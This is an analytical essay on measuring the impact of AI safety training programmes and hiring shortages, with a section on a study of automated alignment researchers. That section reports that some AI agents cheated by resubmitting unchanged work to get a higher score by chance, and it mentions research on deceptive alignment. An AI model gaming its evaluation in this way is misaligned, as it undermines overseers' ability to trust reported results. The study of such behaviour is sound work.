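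The weak point is the word "plausibly", because the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, as the assessment acknowledges, and some of the eight might have started publishing without attending. The assessors also had ties to the camp. Arb's two directors had attended it, and they and the organisers commented on the report before publication, although Holton carried out the investigation independently.

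In the discussion that followed, Holton converted the result into research years, the unit used in the Center for AI Safety's models. At $30,000 per recruit and ten years of research each, the camp would yield 333 research years per $1 million. Applying the models' 20 per cent discount and counting only half the recruits, on the assumption that the rest would become engineers, reduced this to about 75. He noted that a three-year delay before recruits start work would halve it again. Even the halved figure is slightly above the models' result for funding a PhD student, but both are well below their result for paying a talented scientist.

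In response to the audit, ML4Good, which has run short AI safety bootcamps since 2022, published an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. ML4Good reports a response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply and a full cost per outcome. It chose its measures after the bootcamps but before surveying alumni. It has no comparison group yet but says it will aim for one with its next cohort.

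Application forms offer a partial substitute. BlueDot traced 342 people from an early course and found 123 working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believed most of them would not have entered the field without the course. If "most" means 11 to 20 people, the course was responsible for 9 to 16 per cent of the 123. This is close to the 10 per cent that 80,000 Hours used as an illustration. But some of the 20 might have become interested in AI anyway, and some of the 85 might have given up without the course.

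### Using the cutoff as an experiment

Thomas-Walters recommends a regression discontinuity design, a method economists use when a score decides who receives something. Most of these programmes score their applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep the records. Applicants just above the cutoff are probably much like those just below it, so what the rejected group went on to do can be used to estimate what the accepted group would have done without the programme.

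1. The researchers choose an outcome and publish their plan before they see any data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. The programme supplies the scores of accepted and rejected applicants and the cutoff for each round. It needs their consent or another legal basis, because they gave their details for a different purpose.
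3. Someone looks up what the people on both sides are doing, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings, so nobody has to answer a survey. Whoever classifies the jobs should not know which applicants got in.
4. The researchers fit one line to the outcomes below the cutoff and another to those above it. The gap between the lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect.

As an equation:

share in AI safety = a + effect × accepted + b × (score − cutoff) + c × accepted × (score − cutoff)

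Here "accepted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for everyone else, a is the share just below the cutoff, b is the slope below it, and c allows a different slope above it.

Suppose applicants need a score of 70 out of 100 to be accepted. Among rejected applicants, the share in AI safety after eighteen months rises steadily from 40 per cent at a score of 60 to 50 per cent just under 70. Among accepted applicants, it rises steadily from 65 per cent at 70 to 75 per cent at 80. If scores are evenly spread, the two groups average 45 and 70 per cent, a difference of 25 points. The gap at the cutoff is only 15 points, and the other 10 arise because the accepted applicants were stronger to begin with.

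A sharp cutoff in a selection process may not decide who gets a place. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes the summer 2026 round, for which about 2,200 people applied. Language models scored the applications, and the scores set a cutoff for going on to the mentors. About 600 people went on, and the mentors ranked the ones they wanted, which led to about 120 offers. Among applicants for experimental research who passed the cutoff in the ordinary way, mentors ranked none of the 14 with the lowest scores. Applicants just above and just below that cutoff both had almost no chance of a place, so comparing them would not show the fellowship's effect.

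There is no clear cutoff further up either. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* sorts 575 applicants for experimental research into ten groups by score. Mentors ranked 38 per cent of the highest group, but also 30 per cent of the third lowest and only 2 per cent of the fourth lowest. A more useful cutoff lies in each mentor's own list, between the last person to get an offer and the first on the waiting list. A study would have to combine many of these small comparisons. Mentors ranked about 130 of the 575, and the whole programme made about 120 offers, so each round may produce only a few dozen applicants who narrowly missed an offer.

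Near misses also reapply. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2,200 applicants had applied before. Other near misses presumably join a different fellowship. If a third of the near misses in the invented example get the same benefit that way, the gap at the cutoff shrinks from 15 points to 10, even though the programme helps each participant just as much.

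### How much scores say about ability

The best-known evidence that early judgements of researchers are unreliable comes from *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a 2023 post by the researcher Lawrence Chan. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety when they first met the researcher. Using a ten-point scale, the researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed then and rated how promising they seemed now. The average change was 0.05 points, and the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points. The two people who now looked strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

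The average change shows only that the researcher had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. The standard deviation measures how much the changes varied, and 1.37 is large when most ratings fell between 5 and 8. If the changes were independent and followed a bell curve, the lower-rated of two people who started half a point apart would now be rated higher about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for two people who started three points apart. So the ratings would separate strong candidates from weak ones fairly well, but would be only a little better than chance at ranking candidates with similar ratings.

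The researcher guessed the first ratings long afterwards, and so did not take the exercise too seriously. Some of the changes in ratings also reflect real improvement or decline, and judging someone from a single meeting is different from judging an application. Evidence from actual selection also suggests that early ratings predict performance poorly, but it is no stronger. The score that MATS used had almost no correlation (0.05) with performance on an outside work test designed by Anthropic. But only 87 people took the test, and they had already been through selection, which tends to hide a correlation. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* describes BlueDot's selection as "far from accurate". People rated only neutral made up 25 per cent of the course and 20 per cent of its strong participants, so they were only somewhat less likely to do well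 than the others.

A discontinuity design requires only that nothing except acceptance changes abruptly at the cutoff, so the scores don't have to be noisy. Noise does make it safer to include applicants a little further from the cutoff, and a study would need many of them.

### How many people a study would need

Suppose half of the near misses are in AI safety after eighteen months, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 65 per cent. They would usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. For a simple comparison of two groups, that requires:

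people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 166

A slightly more exact formula gives about 170 people in each group. A discontinuity study needs more, because everyone with a high score got in and the analysis has to separate the effect of acceptance from that of being a stronger applicant. If scores are evenly spread over the range studied and outcomes vary linearly with score, it needs four times as many, or about 680 per group. If repeat applications cut the gap to 10 points, the simple comparison needs about 375 people per group and the discontinuity study about 1,500.

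No programme has these numbers in a single round. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, ARENA about 30 and MATS about 120, and many of those admitted were well above the cutoff. But if a third of the 2,000 or so research fellows expected in 2026 only just get in, one year's intake across the field would nearly be enough. The analysis would have to compare applicants within the same programme and round, since a score of 70 may mean quite different things at different fellowships. It would give an average effect across all the programmes, from which we could infer little about any one of them.

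A study that is too small can mislead. With 60 people in each group, an observed gap of 10 points would be compatible with anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 28. One commenter on the audit worried that readers would take such a result to mean the programme had failed. Another replied that failing to find an effect doesn't show there is none, and that a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how likely different effect sizes are, could still help a funder decide.

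### Grants, start-ups and conferences

Studies of this kind are routine in other fields. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) compared applicants just above and just below the funding line for a Dutch early-career science grant. Reviewers had scored the two groups almost identically, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much further research funding, a difference of about €180,000. Bol and his colleagues found no evidence that this gap came from work the first grant had made possible. Winning the grant seemed to help in itself, and the rejected applicants also applied for funding less often afterwards.

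Both mechanisms could operate in AI safety. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 alumni said the programme had improved their skills and 30 said it had strengthened their résumé. If a stronger résumé wins someone a job that a narrowly rejected applicant would otherwise have got, comparing accepted and rejected applicants will show a gain even though the field may not have benefited.

Rejection may also drive people away. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* mentions a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a Redwood bootcamp turned them down. Suppose 50 per cent of borderline applicants would have entered the field if the programme had never existed, but 60 per cent enter after being accepted and 45 per cent after being rejected. The gap between the two groups is 15 points, but 5 of those points are harm to the people who were rejected. With 2,200 applicants and 120 places,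 a programme risks discouraging many more people than it trains.

Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee (2018) used selection cutoffs to study Start-Up Chile, a programme for new companies. They found no evidence that money and shared office space improved the companies' performance, but companies that also received business training did significantly better. A similar study of fellowships could test whether mentoring adds anything to a stipend and a desk, if some programmes offered those without mentoring.

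James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024) did the closest work within effective altruism. They surveyed people who went to the movement's regional conferences and people who did not, and compared how much each group had changed after six months. This method, called difference in differences, removes existing gaps between the groups, but not the effect of anything else that happened to only one of them. For example, people who decide to go to a conference may already be about to change career. One reader put the comparison group's response rate at only about 5 per cent and suspected that the most committed people had replied. Fodor and Tidmarsh could have used the conferences' admissions process to find applicants who were narrowly rejected, but did not.

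### Kidd's objections

Some commenters on the audit wanted a randomised trial, which would give stronger evidence than comparing accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed out. Most of Kidd's objections were to such a trial. MATS depends on mentors who volunteer their time and choose their own trainees, and Kidd thinks the best mentors would not work with people they had not picked. He also expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks one weaker cohort could do lasting damage.

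Thomas-Walters replied that her proposal avoids all of this because it uses decisions programmes have already made. That is a good answer, but a commenter warned that a programme could run the analysis privately and publish only a favourable result. Publishing the analysis plan first would make that harder. Programmes could also hold a lottery for borderline places only. A mentor who cannot decide between two candidates loses little by choosing at random. One commenter suggested giving the loser a certificate for reaching the final selection.

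Kidd also said the results would come too late, because MATS's most important effects, such as new organisations and senior appointments, usually take six to eighteen months to appear. That is a reason not to wait for the next cohort, but it doesn't prevent a comparison of people who applied in 2024, because they all applied more than eighteen months ago.

His objection about the purpose of MATS affects what a study should measure. He says MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not try to recruit only people who would otherwise have stayed out. If MATS brings someone in at twelve months who would have come at twenty-four, a study at eighteen months would wrongly count that person as an addition to the field. Looking again at three years would correct this by separating the people MATS added from those it accelerated, and the fellowship's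 multiplier depends most on that distinction. Suppose 65 per cent of accepted applicants and 50 per cent of near misses are in the field at eighteen months, and 70 and 65 per cent at three years. MATS would then seem to have added about 5 people in every 100 accepted and accelerated about 10.

Finally, Kidd thought an outside evaluator might not do better than Coefficient, because few people have the expertise to judge whether safety research is useful. He would still prefer an outside team that had this expertise. Counting who entered the field takes much less of it, so an outsider could estimate how many people a programme added, and specialists could then debate the value of those people's work.

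### The few best trainees

Someone who selects applicants for ML4Good raised a harder objection. The commenter expects the best three people in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and says the programme exists mostly for those three. Because the top three are nowhere near the cutoff, a study that compares the fifteenth candidate with the sixteenth could find no effect even if the programme transformed the top three's careers.

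Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to find a way into AI safety without help. Their work matters more, but the programme may be less responsible for it. Whether this justifies the design depends on how much better they are. Suppose each of the 12 would do work worth 1 if they entered the field, each of the top three would do work worth 5, and the programme makes each of the 12 more likely to enter by 15 percentage points. The programme then adds 12 × 0.15 = 1.8 through the 12. It adds more through the top three only if it raises their chances by over 12 percentage points, which seems a lot for people who would probably have entered the field anyway.

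However, 1.2 points is enough if each of the three is worth 50. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* thought that even very sharp people in the field might differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. If that is even roughly right, Thomas-Walters's reply fails, because a change in the top people's chances too small for any study to detect could outweigh everything else the programme does. Acceleration would also matter more, since getting someone worth 50 ordinary trainees started three months sooner adds as much as twelve and a half years of an ordinary trainee's work.

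The objection assumes that programmes can tell who the best people are. The ML4Good selector could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted turning out to be in the top tenth. But the senior researcher who rated 60 people had rated one of the eventual top two below average. If the best people are that hard to recognise, some of them will be close to the cutoff, and a study of applicants there would include them. It would still include too few to measure the effect on them, since a single exceptional person on one side of the cutoff could change the result substantially.

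A cutoff study is therefore most useful for deciding whether a programme should grow. The same commenter on grantmaking estimated that one more place at MATS costs $20,000 to $25,000. If a place raises the chance that a borderline applicant works in AI safety by 15 points, each added researcher costs about $130,000 to $170,000, before counting the mentor's time. If it raises the chance by 5 points, the cost is $400,000 to $500,000. A funder could reasonably support the existing programme but not its expansion.

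Measuring the effect on the best trainees would take a different comparison. If a programme chose its participants and then had to cancel because it lost its funding or premises, researchers could follow the strongest of them to see what such people do without it. This would be more useful than studying top applicants who turn down their places, who often do so because they have a better offer and would therefore make the programme look worse than it is.

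## Whether employers are short of recruits

Suppose a fellowship persuades a capable programmer to leave her job, trains her, and helps her get a post at a safety organisation. If the organisation would otherwise have left the post empty or hired someone worse, the field gains. If the runner-up was about as good, the field gains only if the runner-up goes on to do safety work that nobody else would have done. Only the employer saw all the candidates, so career records can't distinguish these cases. Comparing accepted and rejected fellowship applicants can't either, because the runner-up for the post may never have applied to the fellowship.

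The value of one more good applicant depends on how many the employer already has. Suppose the value of qualified applicants' work follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 unit a year and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the employer always picks the best. The first qualified applicant adds 1, because the post would otherwise stay empty. The third adds about 0.08 and the thirty-first about 0.004. The last two figures are too low if a few applicants are many times better than the rest, and too high if employers often fail to recognise the best candidate.

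### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. They included funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety companies and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings on governance come from fewer people.

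The technical organisations' main difficulty was a lack of senior people to supervise juniors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the mentoring suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations had therefore become what MATS calls hyper-selective. They wanted people who could set their own research direction and contribute immediately, and they felt they could not risk mistakes. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a researcher they knew. Ordinary academic references were of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

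If this is right, posts can stay empty while capable juniors look for work. Adding another junior who needs close supervision achieves almost nothing, because organisations already turn such people away. A researcher who can work alone fills an empty post, and one who can also supervise may let an organisation hire several of the juniors it has been rejecting.

MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions and rarely says how many interviewees held each view. It also trains researchers for these employers, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. Its finding that employers cannot absorb more juniors is easier to believe, because it is unwelcome to an organisation that trains them. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar difficulty, with hiring managers struggling to find people who could lead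 work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk.

Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but were stopped by internal headcount rules, so the shortage of supervisors did not explain every unfilled need. When the number of posts is fixed, a recruit who gets one takes it from another candidate. The AI companies also move their own engineers into many of the jobs that put safety research into products, which leaves fewer openings for people from outside programmes.

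### Which recruits are scarce

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek's review of about three years of published material on hiring, concludes that the shortages differ by job. Fellowships supply plenty of young researchers, but there are too few experienced ones to mentor them. Research managers are especially hard to find, although they need not be great researchers. Organisations also struggle to hire senior operations staff, field-builders and grantmakers. Żurek points out that lacking a head of operations can prevent an organisation from hiring several researchers. She cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, which total hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

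Filling one of these gaps can widen another. A grantmaker told Żurek that moving a senior AI safety specialist into grantmaking is usually a big loss to the rest of the field, because other employers need that person too. Recruiting an experienced person from outside the field avoids that loss, although their previous employer may miss them.

Low acceptance rates at research fellowships are poor evidence of a surplus of good junior candidates, because one person can apply to ten fellowships. Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and Pivotal gives about 3 per cent as its usual rate. Żurek also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Either they can't find enough applicants who meet their standards, or their selection is so unreliable that they reject people who do.

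MATS, at least, had a waiting list for its summer 2026 programme. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked 189 applicants as candidates they might take. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7 per cent of all applicants, and put the other 63 on the waiting list. It could probably have found an acceptable replacement if one fellow had turned down a place, but the list would have run out if two thirds had.

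### Where the count of fellows comes from

Żurek writes that 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in 2026. Kairos and Constellation had published the same range earlier that April, when they announced a new residency for people who want to do non-research work. Neither source breaks the figure down by programme. The two sources are also not independent, since Żurek entered the field through Constellation's Astra Fellowship.

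Kairos and Constellation put the number of research fellowships at about 20, which implies an average of 100 to 125 fellows a year each. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time and has announced a move to three rounds a year, or about 360 fellows (MATS 2026). The other 19 programmes would then need to average roughly 85 to 115 fellows a year. Pivotal has had 129 alumni in total from its seven rounds. The estimate is therefore plausible only if a few programmes are very large, most likely remote or part-time ones such as SPAR. Alumni of those programmes may be less ready for a research post than people who have spent three months working full time with a mentor.

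Kairos and Constellation argue that the larger shortage is of generalists, people who run programmes, manage staff, recruit, make grants or found organisations. From their own hiring and about 30 conversations with senior people in the field, they report that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract hundreds of applications but no more than five qualified applicants, and sometimes none. On the bell-curve assumptions above, one more qualified generalist could be worth between ten and several hundred times as much to an employer as one more qualified researcher. These reports are the most direct evidence of displacement anyone in the field has offered, but they are anecdotal and come from two organisations that were about to start training generalists.

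The employers' requirements may create part of the shortage. Żurek thinks that even a junior field-builder needs to know the field and its people well. She also wrote that there were "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. When a reader questioned this, she replied that such people exist but that employers have no obvious place to look for them. Another commenter still found the claim astounding, pointed to the decades of practice in the environmental, labour, religious and health movements, and suggested that AI safety organisations might be looking in the wrong places.

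For some jobs, however, people may be able to acquire that knowledge quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* reports that several managers thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough preparation for a talented person with a few years' relevant experience, except in technical research. So a short course that helps an experienced manager fill a post that would otherwise stay empty could do more good than a long fellowship for another junior researcher.

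These accounts agree partly because they share sources. Żurek had been in AI safety for only four months when she published her review, and she warns that most of it relies on a few organisations, especially MATS. Her section on mentors draws heavily on Teichman's interviews, so the two are little more than one piece of evidence. She found almost no recent public information on governance hiring.

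### What a junior researcher costs in mentoring

The multiplier includes a term for the share of recruits' posts that nobody as good would have filled. In the invented fellowship used earlier to illustrate the calculation, that share was one half and the multiplier was about 1.0. If all the posts would otherwise have stayed empty, the multiplier would be about 2.1. If someone as good would have filled nine posts in ten, it would be about 0.2. For a programme that trains both experienced managers and junior researchers, an average could hide a difference this large between the two groups.

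Junior researchers may also use up supervision, which is what the field is short of. Suppose a senior researcher can supervise four people at a time, and each new researcher needs supervision for two years. Each newcomer then uses half a year of a supervisor's capacity. A newcomer who then becomes a supervisor and stays two more years adds two years of capacity. One newcomer in four has to do this for the group to replace the supervision it used. If only one in ten does, the field ends up with less supervision for everyone else.

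Training itself needs mentors on a similar scale. MATS had about 100 mentors for its 120 summer fellows. At that ratio, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need about 560 to 690 mentors, even if every mentor took fellows three times a year. McAleese counted about 600 people working in technical safety in 2025. Most programmes must therefore give their fellows much less of a mentor's time than MATS does, or find mentors outside the field.

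Field-builders have three replies. The first is that fellowships help employers choose. If an employer leaves a post empty because it can't tell which of 50 applicants can work alone, a mentor who has watched one of them for three months may know whether that applicant can. Suppose the hypothetical fellowship only helped employers fill 24 empty posts six months sooner. That would add 12 years of work, equivalent to 6 years of a staff member's work, and the multiplier would be 0.75 even if every fellow had already been in the field.

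Employers' suggestions fit this account. Some told MATS that three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work without close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Those employers seem to value selection more than training. However, the people who can recommend a newcomer mostly work on established problems, and MATS found that employers currently prefer researchers who can quickly carry out experiments on existing research programmes. Anyone who starts on a neglected problem may therefore find it harder to get a useful reference.

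The second reply is that alumni create jobs by founding organisations. MATS is adding a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, which could increase the number of jobs as well as the number of people competing for them. But new organisations also need experienced supervisors, and may take them from existing ones.

The third reply is that new donors will soon pay for more jobs. In spring 2026 a prediction market cited by Żurek gave an 84 per cent chance that Anthropic would go public by the end of March 2027, which would give its staff much more to donate. But money alone does not supply supervisors. It would help sooner if organisations used it to attract experienced managers from other fields or to raise pay for jobs that people now avoid.

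### Automation and the demand for juniors

Organisations told MATS that they expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They had found that senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they can see when AI-written code is badly designed. Juniors often accept such code and build on it until someone has to rewrite it. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. These are forecasts, and MATS told a reader that it had not formally assessed how well its similar 2024 report had held up.

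*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on the kind of work juniors do. Its AI agents had to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and obeying disguised harmful requests. Chen worked on the paper in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

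For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate program. It then posted the result where the other four could build on it. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

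The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

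Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in technical safety for an average of two and a half years and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Telling the agents to start from a human idea did not improve their results. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a full run cost at most $960. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The $960 excludes the cost of training the small models.

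The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They tried about 150 methods on each problem and kept the best, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, so Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for people, but the human figure is the average across proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either scored zero or failed the test for general ability, which made the human result easier to beat.

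The study covers only problems that already have benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research whose success is hard to judge. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they checked only a few general abilities. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting unchanged work to try for a higher score by chance. None of those methods became a reported result, but someone still has to design monitors like this one.

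Even with these limits, the study is bad news for recruits who drift towards problems with quick, visible results. A benchmark that lets a mentor see a junior researcher's progress can also let a program score an agent's work, so the problems that attract recruits are likely to be among the first that agents can work on. Chen and colleagues propose that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. That leaves work for someone who can tell what is worth measuring, but less for someone whose main skill is running variations on existing experiments. A supervisor with time for four juniors might also prefer to spend some of it directing agents.

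The opposing view is that AI will help newcomers as well as replace them. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that recruits no longer need five years of research experience because models can fill in what they don't know, and that the most capable recruits will already be using models that way. The reply was that managing a group of AI agents still takes some minimum knowledge of AI safety, and that an agent could soon do the job of anyone who lacks it.

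The employers' remarks about careless juniors support the reply, but they date from 2025 and concern engineering more than research. A fellowship could test this by giving newcomers and experienced researchers the same agents and the same unsolved problem. If the newcomers did nearly as well, supervision would matter less and many more recruits could contribute. If they did much worse, automation would increase the shortage of experienced people and reduce the need for everyone else.

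### Hiring records that would test the shortage

Employers could replace most of these impressions with records they probably already have. The simplest is how long it takes to fill a post, but a slow hiring process can look like a shortage. Employers should therefore separate the weeks spent assessing candidates from the weeks when they had no acceptable candidates to assess.

Posts that an employer readvertises, or withdraws without hiring anyone, are better evidence of a shortage. Outsiders could count many of these on 80,000 Hours' public job board, though they would need to ask employers whether they had withdrawn posts for lack of money. If 5% of research posts and 40% of operations posts went unfilled because employers couldn't find a good candidate, a recruit to operations would be far less likely to displace someone than a recruit to research.

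For posts that do get filled, the most useful information to record is about the runner-up. Before the new employee starts, the hiring manager could write down how much worse the runner-up seemed and whether the organisation would have hired them otherwise. A year later, someone could check whether the runner-up was working in AI safety. If most runners-up were nearly as good as the people hired and had left the field, most placements added little. If they had taken other posts that were hard to fill, each placement added nearly one person to the field.

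Managers may exaggerate the gap between their first and second choices to justify their decision. Employers can check this when the first choice turns down an offer and they hire the second. If, after a year, supervisors who don't know the original ranking rate these second choices about as highly as first choices hired for similar posts, employers have more good candidates than they think.

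## Organisations founded, and safety work that sped up AI

Employers' records cover only existing posts, so they miss the new posts created when a recruit founds an organisation. They also miss harm a recruit may do by helping to make AI more powerful, which a hiring manager would not notice. Few recruits do either, so averages don't show their effects, and most of the evidence comes from individual histories. For each history, we need to ask what recruitment contributed, what would have happened without it, and whether people other than the narrator think the result was good.

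### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is the clearest success story. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, described to Bergal how it began, and his account appears in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. In his first week at university, in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. He then did a master's and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and in 2022 he started doing safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. In early 2023 he paused the PhD to join MATS. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals, and that nobody was testing models for it.

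Hobbhahn says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". This is more credible than general gratitude because he gives specific reasons: MATS gave him time to develop a research agenda and run experiments, and he found Apollo's first members there. But MATS did not recruit him to AI safety, which he had been preparing to work in for years. He would probably have worked in it anyway, so the difference MATS made may be that he founded Apollo.

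Hobbhahn also credits the earlier grant, his MATS mentor Evan Hubinger, people in the San Francisco Bay Area who urged him to try, and the philanthropists who provided the starting capital. If Apollo had never existed, someone else might have begun testing for deception a year or two later, as models improved and the gap became more obvious. In that case, by creating Apollo, MATS only accelerated the work.

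There is some outside evidence that other researchers take Apollo seriously. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the state of interpretability research. Its lead correspondence address is at Apollo, and its co-authors include people from Google DeepMind, MIT and METR. That is a good record for an organisation about two years old, but it is not evidence that AI became safer. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in the discussion of *What just happened* that many interpretability researchers think their own field is full of shoddy work and illusory progress. Someone who shares Wentworth's view of the field might also regard tests on present-day models as one of the easier problems. Better evidence of safety would be a company changing or delaying a model because of what Apollo found.

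### Timaeus, and the director of MATS

Jesse Hoogland was at MATS that same winter, also under Hubinger, in a cohort of 58 fellows and 17 mentors. He became executive director of Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested in this question during the programme and then helped to organise two conferences, which led to the research agenda. But *Announcing Timaeus* dates the second conference, on "developmental interpretability", to November 2023, after a hackathon on the same subject in October, so the agenda must already have existed in some form by then.

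Before he joined MATS, Hoogland had earned a master's degree in theoretical physics, co-founded a health-technology start-up and committed himself to AI safety, so he might well have founded something without the programme. MATS probably influenced what he worked on and how soon he started. Timaeus therefore looks more like a case of acceleration than Apollo does, though nobody can say by how much.

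Most of the information about Timaeus's results comes from Timaeus itself. *Timaeus's First Four Months* lists a software package and talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Timaeus in 2024* reports that the organisation's methods now work on models with billions of parameters, which settled its main doubts about whether the approach was practical. Neither report gives evidence that the approach will make powerful systems safer. Hoogland has since left the post and co-founded another organisation, Resolution, according to Manifund's *Jesse Hoogland*. Anyone who counts founders should therefore also check what happened to their organisations.

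A programme can also produce the people who later expand it. Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot and then in its research phase, with John Wentworth as his mentor. He sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, was invited to join the team, and has led MATS with Christian Smith since late 2022. But when Bergal asked Kidd what had influenced him most, he ranked his university effective altruism group first of seven influences and the MATS research phase last. Wentworth might not consider the result a success, given his view of who gets recruited.

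### Two ways to increase safety research

Someone who wants more safety research can train many people to do it or build one organisation that does it well. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented these "two different kinds of philosophies". He thought it very unclear which had done better, but called MATS at the very least competitive and said it had helped produce a huge amount of research he was glad existed. He thought any rule of thumb that would have led people not to work on MATS in its early days had turned out badly wrong.

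This counts for more than praise from a MATS alumnus, because Shlegeris chose the other approach. But he was giving an impression in conversation, and MATS and Redwood are hard to separate. Adam Kaufman did MATS at Redwood and now works there, so both can claim some credit for his research. Redwood has also run bootcamps.

The two approaches can also combine badly. A commenter on *What just happened* thinks many junior researchers copied Redwood's work on controlling untrusted models without understanding the reasons for it, and largely wasted their time. Those reasons depended on Redwood's own position and on the state of AI at the time. Small grants and training programmes seemed to require the junior researchers to start building something by the third day, when six weeks of reading might have served them better. If that is right, the extra research may be worth little even if Redwood's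 research is excellent and MATS's training is efficient.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Richard Ngo's *What just happened* makes the most serious case that people who set out to make AI safe have made it more dangerous. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and was at OpenAI from 2021, so he saw some of these events himself. He argues that alignment researchers helped all three leading companies advance AI while calling much of that work safety.

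His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer that people prefer. Ngo follows the method from a safety proposal to a commercial product:

1. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Human feedback was meant to be a first step towards these schemes.
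2. Researchers tried it on simple behaviour in toy environments, then on language models. At OpenAI this led to InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. Ngo thinks that someone who cared only about making AI more capable would have done almost the same engineering.
3. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, led the push for larger models at OpenAI, partly on the ground that safety research needed them. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this and Irving supported it.
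4. In 2021 OpenAI was building WebGPT, which could browse the internet. One justification was that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project.
5. ChatGPT took ideas from InstructGPT and, Ngo believes, much of its code from WebGPT. A researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Its launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

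DeepMind followed a similar path. Irving moved there from OpenAI and in 2020 helped start its first large language model, Gopher. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, which Ngo considers important for Google's later Gemini models. Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as a way to study alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic was building the predecessor of Claude in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing assistant safer.

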